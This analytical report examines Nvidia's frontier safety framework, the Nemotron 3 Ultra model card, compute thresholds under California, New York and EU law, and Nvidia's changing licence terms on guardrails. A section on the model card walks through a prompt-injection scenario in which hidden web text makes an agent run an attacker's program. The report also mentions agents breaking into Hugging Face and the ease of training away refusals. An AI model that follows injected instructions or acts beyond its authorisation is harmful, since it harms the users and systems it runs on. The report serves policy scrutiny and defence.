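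G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a better rule for comparing models. As METR quotes it, G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model does worse on the relevant tests than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. This is some evidence of safety because evaluators have checked the outside model for the danger in question. Being less capable than the world's best model is much weaker evidence, since the best model may be far above the threshold.

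Magic, the start-up that joined the Seoul commitments alongside Nvidia, also postponed its full set of tests until its models became more capable, but it specified that the tests would begin once they scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark. Nvidia names no benchmark or score that would show it had reached the frontier.

The definition matters because several of Nvidia's promises take effect only if one of its models qualifies as a frontier model. Nvidia says that if a model shows frontier capabilities, it will limit access to the weights to essential staff before release, under rigorous security. It also says it will stress-test frontier models for systemic risks. For its other advanced models, it says only that the framework "can be applied" to find emerging capabilities.

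The MR score avoids this gap because a model gets an MR5 for having a wide variety of undefined capabilities, whether or not it is better than its competitors. Nvidia could therefore say that Ultra is not a frontier model and still send it to the committee without contradicting itself.

### The four hazards and their benchmarks

The document lists four hazards that frontier models may present: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and discrimination at scale. It also proposes existing public benchmarks that could give early warning of these hazards. It does not assign every benchmark to a hazard, but most of the matches are clear.

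| Hazard | Proposed benchmarks | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | WMDP; MBPP, after adaptation | Knowledge useful for attacks; ability to write short programs |
| CBRN weapons | WMDP; MoleculeNet, after adaptation | Knowledge useful for weapons; predictions of molecules' properties |
| Persuasion and manipulation | TruthfulQA, FEVER, GLUE | Common falsehoods; checking claims against evidence; general language skills |
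| Discrimination at scale | BBQ, BOLD | Biased answers and text |

Nvidia suggests two more benchmarks for general use. It would adapt ARC, a set of school science questions, to look for abilities that a model's developers did not intend. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers several kinds of harmful response.

WMDP is the benchmark most relevant to severe misuse. It consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A low score is somewhat reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether the model could guide a beginner through laboratory work. MBPP has a similar weakness because it tests whether a model can write short programs, which is much easier than breaking into a defended network.

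The benchmarks for manipulation are poorly suited to measuring it because they mainly test whether a model can tell true from false, and a manipulative message can be entirely true. GLUE dates from 2018 and covers ordinary skills such as recognising a paraphrase.

Simkin and colleagues admit that few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks, so they add red teaming by human experts and automated scans for known weaknesses before release. To save computing power, they suggest running tests at 50% confidence during development and at 95 to 99% confidence for the model card. This is sensible for routine checks, but the confidence level describes only how precisely a score is measured, so even a precise GLUE score is not evidence about manipulation.

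None of Nvidia's four hazards is a model that acts dangerously on its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among leading developers on three risk areas: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. METR likewise lists automated AI research among the three threats most common in companies' frameworks. Nvidia's first-stage score includes autonomy, but as a measure of whether a product needs a user's approval to act. The team doesn't have to test whether the product would evade that approval. The omission is harder to overlook now than it was in August 2025, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

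Nvidia does propose one way to limit autonomy, which is to restrict long tasks, web browsing and calls to other software. But these restrictions would remove much of the reason to use Nemotron 4, which Nvidia is promoting for agents that write code and do office work.

### Thresholds and conditions for stopping

Most frontier safety frameworks link capability thresholds to required protections. In OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying the model.

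Nvidia's document has no such thresholds. It names hazards, benchmarks and protections, but doesn't specify any test result that makes a particular protection mandatory. It also sets no limit on the residual score for release, so an Nvidia team could follow every step, arrive at a score of 40, and still not know from the published text whether to continue. Simkin and colleagues write that the MR score corresponds to a "maximum permissible harm", but they don't say what that maximum is at any level.

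The Seoul commitments call for such thresholds, and according to the text that AGORA reproduces, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The thresholds can be simple. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a deployment limit that requires its model to answer fewer than one in twenty questions on an internal test of dangerous biology and chemistry. Anyone with the results can check whether the model passed, even if they dispute the test or the limit.

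Nvidia gives just as little detail about its conditions for halting development. METR credits it with having such conditions because of one sentence, which mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Nvidia does not say what would make a pause necessary. Microsoft says it will pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Under its framework, Meta will not release a model that significantly helps with a catastrophic attack but doesn't make one possible. It will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an attack if it cannot reduce the risk.

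METR also leaves Nvidia off its list of companies that promise to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. OpenAI's framework mentions further training as part of testing if OpenAI plans to release the weights, as Nvidia does with every Nemotron model. Nvidia instead proposes to restrict further training of frontier models in NeMo Customizer, its own software for adapting models, but someone with the weights can use other software. The restriction could protect a model that stays on Nvidia's servers, but Nvidia cannot use it to find out what an attacker could do with an open one.

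Even the leading developers' updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Nvidia's gap is larger because it has no capability thresholds, numerical or verbal. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly use such frameworks to hold companies to account. Because Nvidia has not stated any thresholds, it cannot be held to them.

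### Nvidia's case for flexible oversight

Nvidia avoids fixed rules because it develops many kinds of models for many industries, and Simkin and colleagues consider it infeasible to map specific controls to every risk and enforce them everywhere. Engineering teams instead choose the controls that suit their products, and oversight increases with the MR score. Simkin and colleagues describe this as a way to let innovation flourish while keeping development accountable.

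Much of this argument is persuasive. A filter for toxic prompts would be useless in software that finds surgical instruments, and a central office that wrote detailed rules for every product would soon fall behind. But the argument concerns Nvidia's whole range of products, while frontier thresholds would affect only a few. Nvidia could set fixed conditions for releasing an MR5 model and still leave most teams free to choose their controls. Microsoft and Amazon also sell a wide range of technology, and both have published thresholds for their most capable models.

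Flexible oversight also depends heavily on the people in charge. Nvidia says it has separate risk-management teams with the authority to intervene in development timelines, product launches and strategic planning. It also interviews engineers about early warning signs, which could reveal worries that a benchmark would miss. In the published text, Nvidia doesn't name the teams or say whom they report to or what happens if a business leader disagrees with them. The MR5 committee must be "independent", but Nvidia's only example is its own AI ethics committee, so "independent" seems to mean separate from the product team rather than from the company.

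Other developers are more specific. METR records that OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, is responsible for the final decision on a release. G42 lists the four officers on its governance board. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its policy anonymously and promises an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Nvidia's document has no equivalent of Anthropic's anonymous reporting or outside review. It also predates the Joint Commitment of September 2026, under which Nvidia accepted outside evaluation and a board-level committee, so the next version should cover both in more detail.

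Nvidia also prefers its three criteria to a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 uses such a threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified method has "known challenges around reliability", but believe that use, capability and autonomy are a better guide to risk.

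Compute does miss a lot. It cannot distinguish a shop camera from a surgical one, and a specialised biology model may be dangerous despite a small training run. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Two people who see the same records should agree on whether a model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, but they could easily disagree on whether its capabilities are "distinct" or "undefined", and the company making that judgement also wants to release the model.

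Nvidia can use both. In the frameworks that METR compares, Anthropic treats a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, as a reason to consider a full new assessment. Naver, a South Korean internet company, uses the amount of computing as one indicator of capability. Both companies use compute as a signal to look more closely, rather than as a measure of danger. Nvidia could likewise use it to decide which models must go to the committee.

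## Which frontier AI laws reach Nvidia's models

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), enacted in September, requires the large developers it covers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. In the bill's findings, lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. If a covered developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

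Each company therefore writes much of the rule that the state enforces against it, which gives it a reason to write vaguely. Nvidia's promise to pause development "when necessary", for example, would be very hard to break. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The promise is not yet enforceable under SB 53, because the law applies only to developers that have trained a sufficiently large model, or have begun training one and intend to use the necessary compute.

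### California and New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, copies California's main definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Nvidia's revenue is far above that amount, so whether it qualifies depends only on the compute threshold.

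In both states, a large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework that covers, among other things, capability thresholds, protections, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models, and review it at least once a year;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
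- send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- report critical safety incidents to the state;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework.

California and New York word their requirements for frameworks and transparency reports slightly differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required documents as identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

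New York's law is stricter in other ways. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. California's law adds protection for whistleblowers, including an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on the company's investigation.

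Neither state's law exempts open-weight models. Both define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes a Nemotron release. The incident rules suit closed models better. One type of incident is a theft of weights that leads to death or injury, but anyone can download the weights Nvidia publishes. Developers must also report incidents, which are harder to learn about when the model runs on someone else's computer.

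Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Nvidia's framework does not include escape from control.

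Both laws exclude risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, but only if it is available "from a source other than a foundation model". This weakens the argument that releasing a Nemotron model adds no danger because a stronger Chinese model can be downloaded. If a model over the threshold gave expert-level help with a weapon, its developer could not claim the exclusion just by showing that Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the same answer.

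### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its framework, which outsiders can rarely do from published documents. If Illinois uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California and New York, its audits will not reach Nvidia's current models.

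### The European Union's two levels

The EU AI Act also covers models trained with less compute. It places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, a thousandth of the American threshold.

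At the lower level, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights and documentation. Nemotron 3 Ultra probably qualifies, so Nvidia would only need the copyright policy and the training-data summary for it.

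Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities linked to systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including with adversarial attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Such a model also loses the open-source exemption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its capabilities and reach.

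A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories with systemic-risk models must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. Penalties can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than in the American states. For a company with more than $100 billion in revenue, the maximum is more than $3 billion.

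### How much compute Nvidia used

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For every token, each active parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the model.

Nvidia trained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It trained the older Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, on 9 trillion tokens, according to that model's technical report. All 340 billion of Nemotron-4 340B's parameters are active because it is not a mixture of experts.

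| Model | Calculation | Pretraining compute | Share of EU's 10²⁵ | Share of California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 184% | 18% |

The older model is over the EU's compute threshold, but the newer one, Ultra, is probably under it, even though Nvidia calls Ultra its most capable model yet. Ultra needed only about a third of the older model's compute because its router uses a tenth of its parameters at a time. This supports Simkin and colleagues' doubts about compute as a measure of risk. If the mixture-of-experts design lets a developer get more capability from each operation, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold.

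The estimate for Ultra covers only pretraining on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia then trained the model further to handle long documents, fine-tuned it on examples and used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. It also trained more than ten specialised teacher models and used them to guide Ultra's training. Some of the pretraining data was generated by Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and generating it took additional compute.

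California and New York count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but their laws do not mention separate teacher models or data generation. The EU counts more, because a recital in the AI Act (part of its explanatory introduction) includes all activities meant to improve the model before release and names synthetic data generation as an example.

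To reach the EU threshold, Ultra's compute beyond pretraining would need to total 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about half as much as pretraining and equivalent to training Ultra on another 10 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on examples normally takes much less. Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model may generate many long attempts for each improvement, and more than ten teacher models also had to be trained. Ultra is probably below the threshold, but the pretraining figure alone isn't enough to confirm this.

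To reach California's threshold, the model would have to use 14 times as much compute outside pretraining as in it, which is very unlikely. Even a calculation that wrongly treated all 550 billion parameters as active would give 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still below the threshold.

Ultra has 55 billion active parameters. A successor trained on the same 20 trillion tokens would need about 83 billion to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and about 830 billion to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. The planned Nemotron 4 Ultra could therefore plausibly bring Nvidia under the EU's systemic-risk rules while remaining far below the American threshold.

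### When Nvidia modifies another company's model

Nvidia has also built models from other companies' weights. Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B, released in 2025, began as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta reported training with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

In California and New York, the compute for a modified model includes the original training run. Nvidia's version of Llama therefore starts at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, still well below the threshold. If Nvidia fine-tuned an open model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the result would be a frontier model, however little Nvidia changed.

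It is less clear that Nvidia would then be a frontier developer. Both laws define the developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, Nvidia must have used that much itself, so a light modification would produce a frontier model without making Nvidia responsible for it. A regulator could argue that the laws' method of counting compute includes the original training run. The question doesn't affect Nvidia's Llama model, which is below the threshold on either reading.

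The European Commission's guidelines give a clearer rule. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice what Nvidia used to pretrain Ultra. Nvidia's light modification of Llama would use far less than that.

Both approaches are reasonable ways to divide paperwork between companies, but they are poorly suited to the danger of modified open weights. Someone can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute, far less than a third.

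### Nvidia's position under each law

The current version of Nvidia's framework predates SB 53 by a month. Based on the estimate above, SB 53 does not require Nvidia to publish a framework. If Nvidia trained a model over the law's threshold, it would need to add capability thresholds to the document and say more about outside assessors and the risks of using a model internally.

California and New York accept a model card as the transparency report if it contains the required information. Nvidia's card for Ultra already gives the release date, languages, type of output, intended uses and licence, so Nvidia could meet that part of the requirement almost immediately. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments would be harder to provide.

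New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither the Act nor the state's announcement names the companies it covers, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out, so they don't show whether Nvidia has registered. Chip Dispatch gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that must register. Nvidia does not need to register unless it trains a model much larger than Ultra.

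The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code of Practice did not include Nvidia. Signing is voluntary, and the Code's safety chapter concerns only systemic-risk models. The training-data summary is compulsory, and the duty applied to Ultra from the day it was released, since Nvidia's model card lists its deployment geography as global. According to the card, Nvidia also discloses all the datasets it used. Those disclosures provide most of the material for the summary, but a list of datasets is not enough by itself because the summary must follow a template from the AI Office.

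Nemotron-4 340B is more awkward for Nvidia. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. If Nvidia still offers the model then, it will have to meet the systemic-risk duties or persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. It would have a good argument, since much smaller models now outperform the best open models of 2024.

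For Ultra, the voluntary pledge of September 2023 has a wider reach than any of the American laws:

| Commitment or law | What brings a model into scope | Does it cover Nemotron 3 Ultra? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 White House pledge | More powerful overall than the company's current best | Yes |
| Nvidia's own frontier definition | More capable than the most advanced models in existence | No |
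| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No, at about one fifteenth |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with a link to New York | No, at about one fifteenth |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | A large frontier developer's model | No, if the threshold is also 10²⁶ |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | A general-purpose model on the EU market | Yes, with fewer duties if it counts as open-source |
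| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Probably not, at about two thirds before post-training |

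## Model Card++ and what Nvidia fills in

An Nvidia team that completes a Detailed Risk Assessment puts the results in the model card, where outsiders can see them. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they circulated in October 2018 and published in January 2019. They wanted each card to give basic facts about the model and test results broken down by demographic group. A face detector can work well on average and still fail often for dark-skinned women, and a buyer who sees only the average may not notice the failures until the product is in use.

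Nvidia developed its own version, Model Card++, in 2020, according to its post *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, last updated in October 2025. Model Card++ adds four subcards to the usual overview and a "++ Promise" that describes how Nvidia develops software. Nvidia wants engineers, students and policymakers to be able to read the cards, and says it applies the format to every model.

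Nvidia also surveyed developers. About 90% agreed that model cards were important, and 70% would recommend the existing ones as they were. Respondents most wanted information on performance and licensing, followed by ethical considerations. They also asked for more detail on bias in datasets and on safety and security. The post doesn't include the number of people surveyed.

### What the format asks for

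| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Overview | Developer, purpose, licence, architecture, hardware, benchmark scores |
| Data tables | Datasets with their sizes and origins, and the models that generated synthetic data |
| Bias subcard | Participation by affected groups, bias metric, largest difference in performance between groups, mitigation |
| Explainability subcard | Intended users, how the model works, limitations, known risks |
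| Privacy subcard | Use of personal data, frequency of dataset reviews, ways for people to have their data deleted |
| Safety and security subcard | Applications, life-critical impact, removal of harmful and illegal data, restrictions on use |

Most subcard fields are for descriptions rather than measurements. The bias field is labeled "Bias Metric (If Measured)", so a team can fill it in by naming a test. None of the seven fields in the safety and security subcard for Nemotron 3 Ultra is for a test result. A team could therefore complete every field without reporting how often the model produces harmful output.

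Teams can still add results or name their tests. In the card for another model, which also handles video, NVIDIA names four sets of safety tests, mentions its own test data on child safety and dehumanisation, and says it checked for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look harmful).

### The model card generator

Nvidia publishes free templates for Model Card++ and offers early adopters a toolkit that fills them in automatically. As NVIDIA describes it, the user supplies a web address or a file, and the software works in three stages:

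1. It splits the material into chunks and sorts them into documentation, configuration files and code.
2. It searches the chunks for passages relevant to each field, and a language model (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by default) writes the answers using Nvidia's style guides.
3. It puts the answers into a template, which a person can edit before publication.

In Nvidia's tests, the toolkit filled in 91% of fields, and 76% of the completed answers were correct. When Nvidia removed the documentation, leaving mainly code, the toolkit still filled in 61% of fields, but accuracy fell to 28% on a somewhat stricter measure. Nvidia says the toolkit marks missing information as "not found" instead of guessing, but with accuracy that low, it must sometimes be guessing.

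The toolkit could save engineers a lot of tedious work, as long as someone checks its answers. It cannot make up for missing tests, because it only extracts what the developers have already written down. If nobody has measured a model's bias, the toolkit can at most point out the gap.

### What the Ultra card discloses about data

The best part of the Ultra card is its account of the training data. Nvidia lists 226 datasets totalling 14.8 trillion tokens. The main pretraining collections add up to about 12 trillion, roughly three quarters of which is English web text. Nvidia trained the model on about 20 trillion tokens, so it probably used some of the data more than once, but it doesn't explain the difference in the card.

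The tables also name the models that generated much of the synthetic data, including Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models from China, OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5.5, and Microsoft's phi-4. A model can pick up habits from the models that generate its training data, called teacher models. Nvidia found that some of its teacher models occasionally favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and it used keyword filters to remove those examples. Keyword filters can miss a slanted answer that uses ordinary words, but an outside researcher who finds a suspicious pattern in Ultra can use the tables to see which models to check for the same pattern.

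For some datasets, the card gives only a name, although Nvidia writes that "all datasets are disclosed". Many of the post-training sets have no stated size, several have no named generator, and some are private or purchased. Nvidia credits three mathematics datasets to "Nemotron 5.5", which is not the name of any released Nemotron model and may be an internal name or a mistake. Much of the data can be downloaded, though users need Nvidia's approval for most of the code, mathematics and multilingual data.

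The tables are detailed enough to raise questions about Nvidia's own test scores. The card reports that Ultra solves 69.7% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, but it also lists the benchmark as a source for one of the post-training datasets. The card doesn't explain how Nvidia used the benchmark, so it is unclear whether Ultra was trained on problems from the test.

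Nvidia's plans for detecting dangerous abilities have a similar problem. Nvidia generated synthetic tasks from the training portions of TruthfulQA, GLUE, MBPP and ARC, four of the benchmarks that Simkin and colleagues propose as early-warning tests. Ultra's scores on these benchmarks would partly reflect practice on similar questions, so they would be even less informative about new or hidden abilities. Few developers publish enough about their data for an outsider to notice this.

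### Ultra's subcards

The subcards are much less detailed than the data tables. For the bias metric, Nvidia names accuracy on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, but does not give Ultra's score. A question is ambiguous when the text does not contain the answer. For example, if a passage mentions an old man and a young man and then asks which of them is bad with computers, the correct answer is that it is impossible to tell.

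The other answers about bias are not much more informative:

- Nvidia answers "None" when asked how adversely affected groups took part in design and testing. This is at least candid.
- Asked which characteristic shows the greatest difference in performance, Nvidia replies that results vary a lot at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The question was about characteristics such as age or religion.
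- The only characteristic Nvidia mentions in its answer about reducing bias is age.
- Nvidia tested for bias only in English, although it lists ten supported languages. English also makes up about 87% of the post-training examples in the card's language table.

Nvidia provides more figures on the training data than on the model's behaviour. In a sample of the data, for example, about 12% of texts mentioned gender explicitly, and male-only references significantly outnumbered female-only ones. These figures may help explain a bias found in the model, but they don't show whether it has one. In the explainability subcard, Nvidia says it tested Ultra for comparable outcomes across nine characteristics, including disability, nationality and religion. It gives no results for any of them, although results by group were what Mitchell and colleagues most wanted from model cards.

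Some of the explainability answers seem to come from cards for other models. Nvidia lists the intended users as people who work with conversational AI "and image content", but Ultra handles only text. Nvidia also says the model predicts the next token using "multiple self-attention layers". Ultra has some attention layers, but most of its layers are of other types, as Nvidia correctly states in the overview.

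Ultra's privacy subcard has three general paragraphs instead of the usual questions and answers. Nvidia says it complied with privacy law and used filters to help prevent the model from reproducing personal data. In its *Privacy Subcard* for a different model, Nvidia answers more specific questions, such as whether people can have their data deleted. It doesn't answer that question for Ultra, which it trained on a large part of the public web.

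Ultra's safety and security answers are the same as those in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano*, apart from the licence terms, although Ultra has 18 times as many parameters. Most of the answers concern removing harmful material from the training data. Nvidia used the same content-safety dataset for both models, so some repetition is reasonable. But a much more capable model can create risks that a small one does not, and the answers don't address this. Neither subcard includes results from dangerous-capability tests.

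Two of the shared answers also needed a closer look before publication. Nvidia describes Ultra's life-critical impact as "Not Applicable", while the overview recommends the model for "high-stakes" analysis. In both cards, Nvidia's answer about child sexual abuse material mentions an internal dataset "specialized for minority sexuality", where it presumably meant sexual content involving minors.

The later card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning also seems to have been checked hurriedly. In it, Nvidia tells users to download software from what appears to be an internal Nvidia server, next to a note reminding staff to replace the address "before publish". The note refers to a checklist, so Nvidia has a review process, but it missed this error.

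### The warning about prompt injection

The Ultra card's most useful safety information is under known risks in the explainability subcard. Nvidia warns that it optimised the model to follow instructions, which makes it more susceptible to jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model break its own rules) and to prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the model will read, and the model follows them against its user's interest. Nvidia says the consequences can include "remote code execution", in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

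Suppose a company gives Ultra command-line access and asks it to research a software problem. A web page it opens contains hidden text telling it to download and run a program. If Ultra follows that instruction and nothing outside the model blocks the command, the attacker's program runs on the company's machine with Ultra's permissions.

This warning is unusually frank for a product that Nvidia promotes for building agents. Nvidia also recommends adding guardrails and filtering the data that reaches the model. But a reader who goes straight to the safety and security subcard will miss the warning. The card also gives no attack success rate, so a customer cannot tell whether such an attack works once in three attempts or once in a thousand. None of the 17 benchmarks that Nvidia reports in the overview measures resistance to attack.

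### Comparison with Anthropic's system card

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a system card because it covers both the model and the protections around it. The current one accompanies Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the system card section by section, so the card's contents can be compared with Ultra's.

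| Subject | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Detailed account of stages, 226 datasets, many named teacher models | A summary of training |
| Dangerous capabilities | No results | Sections on biological threats, autonomy and cyber risks |
| Prompt injection | A warning without figures | A section on prompt injection in agentic systems |
| Safeguards | Advice to add guardrails | A chapter on safeguards and harmlessness |
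| Alignment | No assessment | An updated assessment of alignment risk |
| Outside evaluation | None mentioned | A report by METR on capabilities |
| Model welfare | Not covered | An assessment |

Nvidia is far more open about how it built its model. It also links to the software and settings behind most of its benchmark scores, so others can repeat the tests. Anthropic covers much more of what could go wrong, and readers can dispute its reasoning. Mowshowitz, for example, objects strongly to how Anthropic treats one of the threats from autonomous AI. Nvidia's card does not assess Ultra's severe risks, so outsiders have no such judgement to challenge.

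Anthropic and Nvidia have different reasons to publish. Anthropic's models are more capable, and most of its customers can use them without knowing which datasets they were trained on. Nvidia's customers often want to retrain the model, so they need the data and the training recipe. But they also need safety results, perhaps more than Anthropic's customers do, because they have to provide the protections themselves.

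### Shared responsibility

Nvidia writes in the Ultra card that trustworthy AI is "a shared responsibility" for which it has set up policies and practices. It says developers who use the model should make sure that it meets their industry's requirements and should address "unforeseen product misuse". Nvidia recommends testing each component and then the complete system before deployment. It also suggests bias audits and further training on demographically balanced data, and provides a form for reporting security flaws and other concerns.

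Customers can test their own products better than Nvidia can, but they depend on Nvidia for information about the model. A bank choosing filters for an agent needs to know which attacks work against Ultra and how often. If the card omits that information, every customer has to repeat the same tests, and smaller companies may skip them.

Ultra's licence, OpenMDW-1.1, divides responsibility much less evenly. The user is "solely responsible" for any due diligence on the model, and the provider accepts no liability for harm. Such disclaimers are normal for free software, but they mean that Nvidia's share of the responsibility is a promise about its own conduct, which a customer would find difficult to enforce through the licence.

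### What happens to a user who removes the guardrails

Nvidia has changed its licence terms on safety guardrails several times. The original Open Model License did not mention guardrails (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025, Nvidia had added a clause that automatically ended users' right to use the model if they bypassed, disabled or weakened one of its safety guardrails (NVIDIA, 2025). In October, it relaxed the clause to let users replace a guardrail with a "substantially similar" one suited to their purpose (NVIDIA, 2025). It then dropped the clause from its newer licences, starting with the Nemotron Open Model License in December (NVIDIA, 2025).

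| Licence | Date | Effect of removing guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Model License | June 2024 | None |
| Same, revised | April 2025 | All rights end |
| Same, revised again | October 2025 | All rights end unless the user substitutes a similar guardrail |
| Nemotron Open Model License | December 2025 | None |
| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | April 2026 | None |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | May 2026 | None |

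OpenMDW-1.1 comes from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. In the foundation's announcement, Nvidia's Kari Briski said that adopting the licence would help establish "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models" (Linux Foundation, 2026). Nvidia had used it for 19 models by August, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), which contains the licence's full text. The licence lets people use the model "without restriction", but they must keep the licence and copyright notices when they pass the model on. They lose their rights if they start a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, so a novelist who sued over the training data would lose the licence. Someone who removed Ultra's refusals to help with cyberattacks would keep it, although criminal law would still apply to the attacker.

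In the Ultra card, Nvidia still advises users not to circumvent guardrails without a "substantially similar guardrail appropriate for your use case". The October 2025 licence used the same words as a binding condition, but they are now only advice. Ultra's licence, OpenMDW-1.1, also omits the older licence's requirement to follow Nvidia's Trustworthy AI terms, which prohibit uses such as illegal surveillance. Nano's card refers users to the older licence, so Nvidia placed stricter conditions on its small model than on its largest one.

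The change matters for businesses that operate openly, though it probably makes little difference to anonymous attackers. Under the older licence, Nvidia could have told a company selling an "uncensored" version of its model to stop, or asked a website to remove the files, but it has given up that power over Ultra.

But the old clause also created problems for careful users. Under the April 2025 wording, a company that accidentally weakened the model's refusals while retraining it might have lost its rights. The clause would also have penalised a safety researcher who removed the refusals to find out what an attacker could do with the model. OpenMDW-1.1 clearly allows that test, and anyone with enough hardware can now run it on Ultra without asking Nvidia.

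## How Nemotron models are trained for safety, and how they behave under test

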